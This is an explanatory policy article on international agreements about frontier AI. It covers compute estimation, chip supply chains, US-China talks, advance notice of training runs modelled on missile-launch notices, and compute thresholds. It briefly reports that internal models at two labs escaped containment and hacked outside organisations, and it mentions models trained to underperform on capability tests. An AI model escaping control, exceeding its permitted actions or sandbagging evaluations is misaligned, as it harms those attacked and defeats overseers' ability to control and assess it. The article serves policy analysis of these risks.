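# International agreements on frontier AI safety: notice of large training runs, containment and enforcement

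## Frontier training and the case for agreements between states

International agreements on frontier AI safety are arrangements between governments about the most capable AI systems of their time. Proposals vary in ambition. Under some, states would tell one another about very large training runs or warn one another after an accident. Under others, they would set common standards for containing powerful models, limit development, or open data centres to foreign inspectors. Little of this exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies build almost all of these systems, agreed to start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but no treaty restricts what either country may train.

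A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these values in a training run, by running data through the model on specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge.

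In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then add filters and tools and release the product, either through their own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

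AI models can be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had escaped containment and hacked outside organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world.

Developers have also changed how they divide training between stages. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pre-training about a million-fold, but developers have since turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. The final run that produces a named model also follows a longer search. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate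 that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures cover only three companies and measure money rather than computation. Still, a government that is told only about final runs may learn about a small part of what its rival's laboratories do.

### How to estimate the size of a run

The usual measure is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. For language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

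training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Its entry in *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP both by the formula and from Meta's paper.

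An outsider who does not know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate a run's total computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. According to a textbook chapter by ttsugriy, the Llama run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for about 54 days. At 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, and with the 30 to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI regards as typical of large runs, the total is between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In this case, the chips and dates alone are enough for an estimate within a factor of two.

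Training compute is harder to estimate for other models. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek describes its V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, with more than 32 trillion tokens of pre-training. The formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters and about 3.1 × 10^26 with all of them, which is 33 times as much. Reinforcement learning adds more compute, and Epoch AI records later fine-tuning separately from its main figure. Where a developer publishes little, Epoch AI's margin of error grows to a factor of about 31 in either direction. These uncertainties affect any compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a duty applies.

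### What a run needs, and who can supply it

The first physical need is electricity. Epoch AI estimates a run's power draw by taking the power of each chip, adding 82% for the servers around it and then about 8% for cooling and other losses in the building. By this method, 16,384 H100s at 700 watts each draw about 22 megawatts, and 100,000 draw about 138. Meta's Llama 3 paper, in a passage quoted by Willison, reports that power draw can swing by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips start, stop or wait together, enough to strain the grid.

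AI chips come through a very narrow supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan buys those machines and has a near-monopoly on manufacturing AI chips. Nvidia in the United States designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, and Fortune (2024) reported that it designed more than 90% of those used for AI development. That figure is old, and Google, for one, trains on processors it designs itself, but the concentrated supply chain gives the few governments with authority over these firms unusual leverage.

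Washington uses that leverage by restricting China's access to high-end chips, though it has allowed licensed sales of some, such as Nvidia's H200, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The leverage may be shrinking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200 were few because China was trying to build its own stock of chips, as 張 reported in *中美元首達共識 凡涉AI技術軍事決策須有人類參與*. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. This spreads existing capabilities cheaply but does not directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

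The United States and China therefore dominate frontier training. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's count cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The American companies at the frontier in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers close behind include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish many of their models as open weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model available when it was released, and the next two The Decoder listed were from Moonshot and Z.ai. Other countries have capable developers, such as Mistral in France, but they are far behind. Stanford's AI Index counted 59 notable American models last year and one British model,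 according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

An agreement between two governments could cover most frontier training for now, but that may not last. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

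### The argument for agreements, and who disputes it

The case for agreements has three premises: some harms from frontier AI cross borders, no state can prevent them alone, and competition discourages each state from acting first. If all three are true, no state will act first, even though every state could be safer under a common rule than under any rule it adopts by itself.

On the first premise, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that three dangers threaten Americans, Chinese and everyone else: cyberattacks that cripple infrastructure, help for individuals who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over the models themselves. Hardly anyone denies that a cyberattack can cross a border, but people disagree about how serious the dangers are and which of them deserve an agreement. The *International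 AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, defined as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The July incidents came later and cast some doubt on that judgement, though they fell short of the definition because the companies regained control. President Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". China Central Television, in a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for talks, asked for a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, which suggests that Beijing suspects some American talk of danger is about market share.

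The second premise rests on how easily software crosses borders and how little authority regulators have beyond their own. American regulators cannot give orders to a laboratory in Hangzhou, but a model published there can run in Ohio. China is exposed in the same way, and the Center for American Progress supposes that Chinese leaders fear an uncontrollable model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from their own. Bessent disputes the premise most directly. He told CNBC that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best American defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* gives the same argument with cyberattacks as the threat. The argument has some force against cyberattacks, because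 a defender with the better model may find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. It has much less force against an accident at the leading laboratory, such as the one in July.

Bessent accepts the third premise, at least for a pause. "We can't pause," he said on September 8, because the Chinese would not. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues more generally that restraint is rational for either side only when it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem. If each government would hold back once it was certain of the other's restraint, reliable information about the rival might be enough to overcome this. If it would use the chance to pull ahead, information alone would change nothing and an agreement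 would need penalties. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests the second case.

This view also has dissenters. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, since safer Chinese models would benefit everyone. US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, and her remarks quoted by VOA include no condition about China. The US government has itself sometimes acted first, as in 2026, when it held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but left Chinese open-weight models alone. Those restrictions were short and applied to release rather than training, so they show that a state will accept a small handicap but are little evidence that it would accept a large one.

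Someone who accepts all three premises may still doubt that an agreement between states would work. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that cheating is hard to detect in a general-purpose technology and that great powers are reluctant to limit something whose military value they cannot yet judge. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but also that he and Xi Jinping both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Perhaps he objects to a world regulator but not to an agreement with China.

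### Five kinds of obligation

States could promise one another quite different things. Suppose a company plans the run in the example above, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Under a duty of *advance notice*, its government tells another government or an international body about the run before or during it. The company may still proceed as it likes, but a rival learns something about the company's plans.

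A government sends an *incident alert* after something has gone wrong. If the model breaks into a foreign bank during a test, for example, the government warns the others so that they can protect themselves and do not mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The US-China channel is for such alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes it as a direct line for serious incidents.

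Under *containment standards*, the company may do the run only behind barriers that both states have agreed on, such as a test network with no route to the internet and tight control over who can copy the weights. *Limits on development* determine whether the company may do the run at all. A limit can be a ceiling on computation, a pause for a fixed time, or a red line, which is a capability or use that the parties agree no one may develop or permit.

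*Inspection* obliges a state to let outsiders check its compliance, for instance by examining chips and records at a data centre. It does not directly make any model safer, but it gives each side grounds for believing that the other has kept a promise. The need for it rises with the temptation to cheat. A government can use an alert line without inspections, but it would be rash to stop its own training if it had only a rival's promise to rely on. Inspection is also the most intrusive of the five, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see trade or military secrets.

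### Binding and non-binding commitments

The same obligation can take several forms. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, so a state that breaches it commits a legal wrong. Arms control treaties usually come with means of verification, as did New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026.

A political commitment is a public statement of what governments intend, and a government that breaks it damages only its reputation. The Pax Silica declaration on supply chains for chips and AI, a US-led text with 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, is explicitly non-binding. Trump and Xi reached an even weaker understanding in November, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced it on television, and according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains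 it. The White House Accord of September 29 is a similar promise, but from companies rather than states. Trump described it as "morally binding", while IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that it creates no enforceable federal requirements.

Confidence-building measures, as War on the Rocks defines them, are also voluntary and non-binding, but their distinct purpose is to make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, so that neither enters a conflict by accident. The standard example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a 2011 European agreement. War on the Rocks places the US-China dialogue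 and incident channel in this category because they include no verification or enforcement and restrain neither country's AI.

In each of these forms, governments make the promise, while companies hold the information and do the training. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing power. Delo adds that no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Chinese authorities have far more power over their companies, but several agencies share the supervision and some lack the technical skill to judge a frontier model. If Washington promised Beijing advance notice of every large run now, it would have to rely on its own companies' goodwill or persuade Congress to compel them.

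## Advance notice of large training runs

Private companies do nearly all frontier training, so advance notice of a run requires two steps. The company notifies its own government, and that government then notifies another state or an international body. Several governments have written rules for the first step, but none has yet promised to take the second.

Registration is purely domestic, since a company enters its model or training run only in a record that its own government keeps. Licensing goes further than notice because the company must wait for permission. Publication reaches everyone, but the developer chooses which details to publish and usually waits until it has finished the model.

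### Domestic duties to report

The closest thing to a general duty of advance reporting was American, and it lasted less than fifteen months. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the White House told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a powerful general-purpose model. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence. Companies had to tell the federal government about:

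- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at the chip speed used in the Llama estimate above.

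The order also directed the department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The US government would have learned of some Chinese training runs through these reports without China's consent, while giving China no information about American runs.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter any run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

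Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary review before release, applies at a later stage. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify, so the government may not learn of a training run until there is a model to test. The Congressional Research Service says coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission once the model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must give notice without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so they can know early that a model will pass the threshold, and the deadline can fall before training ends.

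American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe also have this duty, so some information already crosses borders. But it comes from the companies, and the Commission has no duty to pass it on to the US or Chinese government. The Act also exempts systems made only for military purposes, and it may not cover a model that its developer never puts on the European market.

China's rules depend mainly on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express. Such a company may need a security assessment and a filing before launch, and regulators can inspect the service's training data and algorithms. A company that trains a model only for its own use seems to have nothing to file. Zhao adds that merely publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service, which is a large gap because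 China's leading developers publish so many of theirs. Under the newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, developers should check safety during training, but the framework is only guidance.

None of these rules obliges a government to inform another state.

### Proposals for notice between states

In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. The dialogues' Venice statement of September 2024 proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt basic safety measures, including registration and disclosure. The main aim was for each government to see what was happening inside its own borders. Neither statement specifies what the United States would tell China about a particular run.

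The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has produced a far more ambitious draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and larger runs would be illegal. A developer could hardly get approval without first describing the run, so the draft includes advance notice as part of licensing.

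Scher and colleagues would find AI chips by combining mandatory reports with supply-chain records, intelligence, monitoring of electricity use, inspections on demand and whistleblowers. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Governments have so far discussed notification only for incidents. On September 20, 2026, Bessent said that the United States had proposed to China a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". A few days later, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's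 development, dangers and benefits, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). That agenda is broad enough to include training plans.

### Models from arms control

Military rivals have long warned each other about activities that could look like an attack. On May 31, 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement of only six short articles on missile launches. *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (Federation of American Scientists copy, 1988) requires each side to give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the re-entry vehicles will come down at least 24 hours before launching either type of missile.

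The agreement leaves the notifying side considerable freedom. A notice is valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. A cancellation doesn't need one either. For a launch from a submarine, the notifying side only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. It also decides how large an impact area to declare. It does not have to reveal the missile's design, its payload or the purpose of the launch, and the agreement provides for no inspections.

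The two governments reached this agreement by taking one easy provision out of a hard negotiation. Launch notice was part of the draft START treaty on strategic weapons, and both sides had already proposed similar wording for it. According to a statement from Reagan's White House, the Americans suggested in mid-May that the two sides settle it separately. They signed about two weeks later, whereas START took until 1991.

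The agreement to give notice of missile launches has proved durable. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, who wrote a history of these notices (*Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026), know of no reported disruption since 1988. Russia says it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. It notified Washington before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024.

In 2000 the two countries agreed to more ambitious plans. They would share early-warning data at a joint centre in Moscow and report many more launches, both before and after each one. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax stopped them from carrying out either plan. The table compares several such agreements.

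| Agreement | Minimum notice | What it covers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1988 | 24 hours | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Still in use |
| US-Soviet, 1989 | 14 days | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | Still in use |
| US-Russian, 2000 | 24 hours, with a second report within 48 hours after launch | Most ballistic missile launches and all space launches | Never carried out |
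| India-Pakistan, 2005 | 72 hours | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | In use, but each side complains of missing notices |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | 42 days | Exercises with at least 9,000 troops | Russia evaded it |

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The cases are consistent with this conclusion, but there are few of them, and agreements on missile launch notices may have lasted because launches are easy to detect. Satellites detect the launch of a large missile within minutes, so a notice reveals little that the other side would not soon see, and a missing notice would quickly be discovered. A training run is much harder to detect from outside.

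The Vienna Document, the European agreement under which Russia stopped sharing military data in 2023, covers slower activities. Participating states must give notice of any exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The current version, the *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), requires 42 days' notice and, for larger exercises, the admission of foreign observers. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states had promised only 21 days' notice, and only for manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops.

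According to War on the Rocks, Russia got around the rules by consistently under-reporting the number of troops in its exercises to keep observers away, and by holding large "snap" exercises without notice. The document permits some of this, because when commanders give their own troops no warning, the state need only notify others when the exercise begins. States normally update the document every five years, but the German Federal Foreign Office writes that this has been impossible since 2016 because of Russia. An agreement on training runs would face similar evasion, for example if a developer reported a run as slightly smaller than the threshold or claimed to have started it at short notice.

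Some features of these agreements would suit training runs. Under the 1988 agreement, notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff there test the line with human contact every two hours. A similar pair of offices could handle AI notices, so that messages go to people who know what to do with them. An annual calendar like the Vienna Document's calendar of planned exercises would also work, because companies book chips and electricity months ahead.

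A bigger difficulty is that a large training run takes months, whereas a ballistic missile flies for about half an hour. The developer may enlarge the run, restart it from a saved copy or abandon it, and may later continue training the same model with reinforcement learning. An AI notice would therefore need a window longer than four days and a duty to report major changes. Each notice should also cover only one run. The India-Pakistan agreement allows several launches in the same window, which Alberque and colleagues list as a weakness because a country could hide a surprise attack among the tests.

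A government also knows about its own missile launches in advance, while a company may hide a training run from its government or give it false figures. An agreement would have to settle whether a state is in breach when it unknowingly passes on a company's lie. If the state is not in breach, it has a reason to avoid questioning its companies closely. If it is, it needs the power to demand records and punish false reports, which goes well beyond what any American federal rule on AI now provides.

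China's record on giving notice of missile launches suggests that it might prefer an informal arrangement, which would let it give notice when it chooses without a duty to do so every time. It signed an agreement with Russia in 2009 but has refused one with the United States, for fear of exposing its operations and helping American intelligence. Yet when it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024, it notified "relevant countries", including the United States. But informal notices are easy to stop. In 2004 Russia began sending them under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary multilateral arrangement for missile launches, and it stopped in 2008, partly because the United States had not complied.

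### A sample notice

Suppose an American company plans a pre-training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formula in the previous section, this is enough to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, since 6 × (10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 88 days and draw about 138 megawatts.

A minimal notice on the model of the 1988 agreement could read:

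> The United States notifies the People's Republic of China that a developer under its jurisdiction plans to begin a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP between March 1 and March 28, 2027, in the western United States.

China would learn from this that a very large run was about to start, but not its purpose, full size or end date. It could probably guess the developer, because only five American companies are at the frontier and few are likely to have enough idle chips in that region. It would learn nothing about the model's design or the quality of the company's engineering.

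A full notice would contain much more:

> The United States notifies the People's Republic of China that Company X plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at its data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, from March 9 to about June 5, 2027. The company will use 100,000 H100 chips to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning will follow until August, using up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only 40 named employees can copy the weights. The company will test the model for cyber and biological capabilities on a network with no route to the internet, and the United States will report the results within 14 days.

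This version is useful for safety because Chinese officials could ask about the isolated network or object that the tests come too late. But they would also learn when and where the finished weights will exist, which would help a thief. They could work out how efficiently the company uses its hardware from the number of chips, the dates and the total computation. Running at full speed for 88 days, the chips could do about 7.5 × 10^26 operations, so a total of 3 × 10^26 means 40% utilisation.

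Another government can sometimes work out numbers that a notice leaves out. Total computation, active parameters and training tokens are linked by the formula, so any two give the third. If the notice gave the total computation and the number of tokens, China could divide 3 × 10^26 by 6 × (5 × 10^13) and recover the 1 trillion parameters. A safer compromise would be to give computation only as a broad band, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and use the rest of the notice to describe safeguards and planned tests. Those details are the most useful to a government that fears an accident, and they reveal less about how to build the model.

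### Whether notice would make either side safer

Supporters can make three arguments for advance notice. First, a government that knows about a run is less likely to panic when the model appears. Second, notice gives governments time to prepare. In the example, China would have at least the three months of training, and probably more with later training and tests, to repair weaknesses in its banks and power grid. Third, an agreement would make undeclared runs a violation, which they are not today. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese run, the missing notice would be enough to establish a breach, and Washington would not have to prove what the model was for.

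A notice gives the amount of computation, but governments care about capabilities, which a developer may not know until it has tested the model. This weakens the argument about preparation, though a government can still strengthen its general defences without knowing exactly what is coming, and a commitment to share test results would help. The argument about violations seems stronger, but it depends on a real chance of discovering them. If that chance is small, honest states would send notices and a dishonest one would learn their plans without revealing its own.

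Opponents worry first about leaks. Mutual suspicion is high. The Straits Times reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, and that China called the accusation groundless. Every notice also requires the sender's government to collect information, which can attract thieves. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the model details and cyber-threat data that federal agencies will hold under the June 2026 order. Most of the objection applies only to a full notice, because a minimal one contains no design to steal.

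Another objection is that notice could speed up the competition. A Chinese official who reads about a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP might demand a larger one, and in some formal models of technology races, more information can make a race more dangerous. But governments also race when they lack good information. In the late 1950s American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the United States expanded its own in response. Accurate notices should calm a rival that has been assuming the worst, but they may spur on one that has underestimated the other side, at least at first.

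Notices that name data centres would also give an attacker a list of targets. India and Pakistan faced a similar problem with their nuclear facilities. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's sites, and since 1992 they have exchanged the coordinates every year, even during severe crises. An AI agreement could also include a promise not to attack the listed sites. A data centre that draws 138 megawatts is hard to hide, so its address may add little to what a major power already knows. The address of a small, hidden site would be far more sensitive. An AI notice could name only the region of such a site, much as the 1988 launch agreement lets states give only a broad area for launches from submarines.

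### Secret military runs and runs in two countries

If an agreement exempted military training runs so that defence ministries could keep them secret, it would leave out the runs a rival fears most, and a company could avoid giving notice by taking a military contract. The exemption would also be hard to apply, because armed forces use civilian models too. For example, a memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 directs American security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff.

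The 1988 agreement suggests a better rule. It covers some of the most secret weapons either side owns, and both sides can accept that because the notice contains so little. An AI agreement could likewise require minimal notice of every run above the threshold, whoever conducts it, without requiring states to disclose its purpose. A ministry that wanted to surprise its enemy could still withhold notice, but it would be in breach, and states that complied would not have to reveal which of their runs were military.

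A company can also split a training run across countries. Suppose the company in the example divides its 3 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four countries. If each government counted only the computation on its own soil, each would count 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^26, and nobody would send a notice. The agreement therefore has to count the run as a whole.

The government with authority over the company is best placed to report the total, because it can demand the company's plans. The US-Russian agreement of 2000 would have taken a similar approach to space rockets, with each country reporting its own launches even from another state's territory. The countries where the chips are located should also report their share. Cloud companies there could provide the customer's name and the size of the order, much as Executive Order 14110 was meant to require for foreign customers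 of American clouds. If an American company trains partly on chips in Norway, and Norway reports its share but the United States reports no run, one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something, and the other parties can ask which. If Norway never joins the agreement, the other parties have only the American notice.

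## Deciding which training runs count

Before governments can promise to report, contain or forbid training runs, they have to agree on which runs the promise covers. Nearly every proposal covers runs that use more than a set amount of computation.

### Why computation is the usual trigger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using the amount of computation to decide which training runs count. A large run costs so much that developers work out its size before they start, so a government can ask for the figure in advance. Using a chip rental price they call optimistic, they estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. A high threshold therefore does not affect universities and small firms. Cloud companies can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

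Computation also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which show that models trained with more computation make smaller errors when predicting text. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if it fails or someone misuses it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose, but argue that computation is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. A capability test is easier to cheat, since a developer can train a model to do badly on it.

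### The thresholds and the models above them

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rescinded American order of 2023 used 10^26, as does California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, reports reference points near 10^26 in South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework. It also describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for an international band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty sets its ceiling far lower, at 10^24.

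The table sorts published models by these thresholds. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025, except those for Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The V4-Pro figure comes from the formula, using active parameters.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Examples above it | Largest example below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Qwen-2 (3.0 × 10^24), Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24), DeepSeek V4-Pro (9.4 × 10^24) | Llama 3 8B (7.2 × 10^23) |
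| 10^25 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) |
| 10^27 | None known in July 2026 | Grok 4 |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It inferred its estimate for GPT-4.5 from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is too low by that factor, GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out.

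A threshold of 10^27 might cover no training runs for some time, or none that outsiders know of. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run should have passed 10^27 about five months after Grok 4 came out in July 2025. A year later, Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Developers may have used their chips for other work, or they may have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs.

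### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less computation each year to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

computation needed = computation needed today ÷ r^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same capability will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's largest while staying well below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

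Computation is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Combined with threefold gains in efficiency each year, this would cut the cost of matching a $70 million run to about $4 million in two years.

Nobody knows *r* well. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, but it bases this on the falling price of running models, so it only weakly supports a figure for training.

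Other estimates are much further apart. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. After allowing for post-training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold from the same models, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

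| Annual fall in computation needed | Needed after two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

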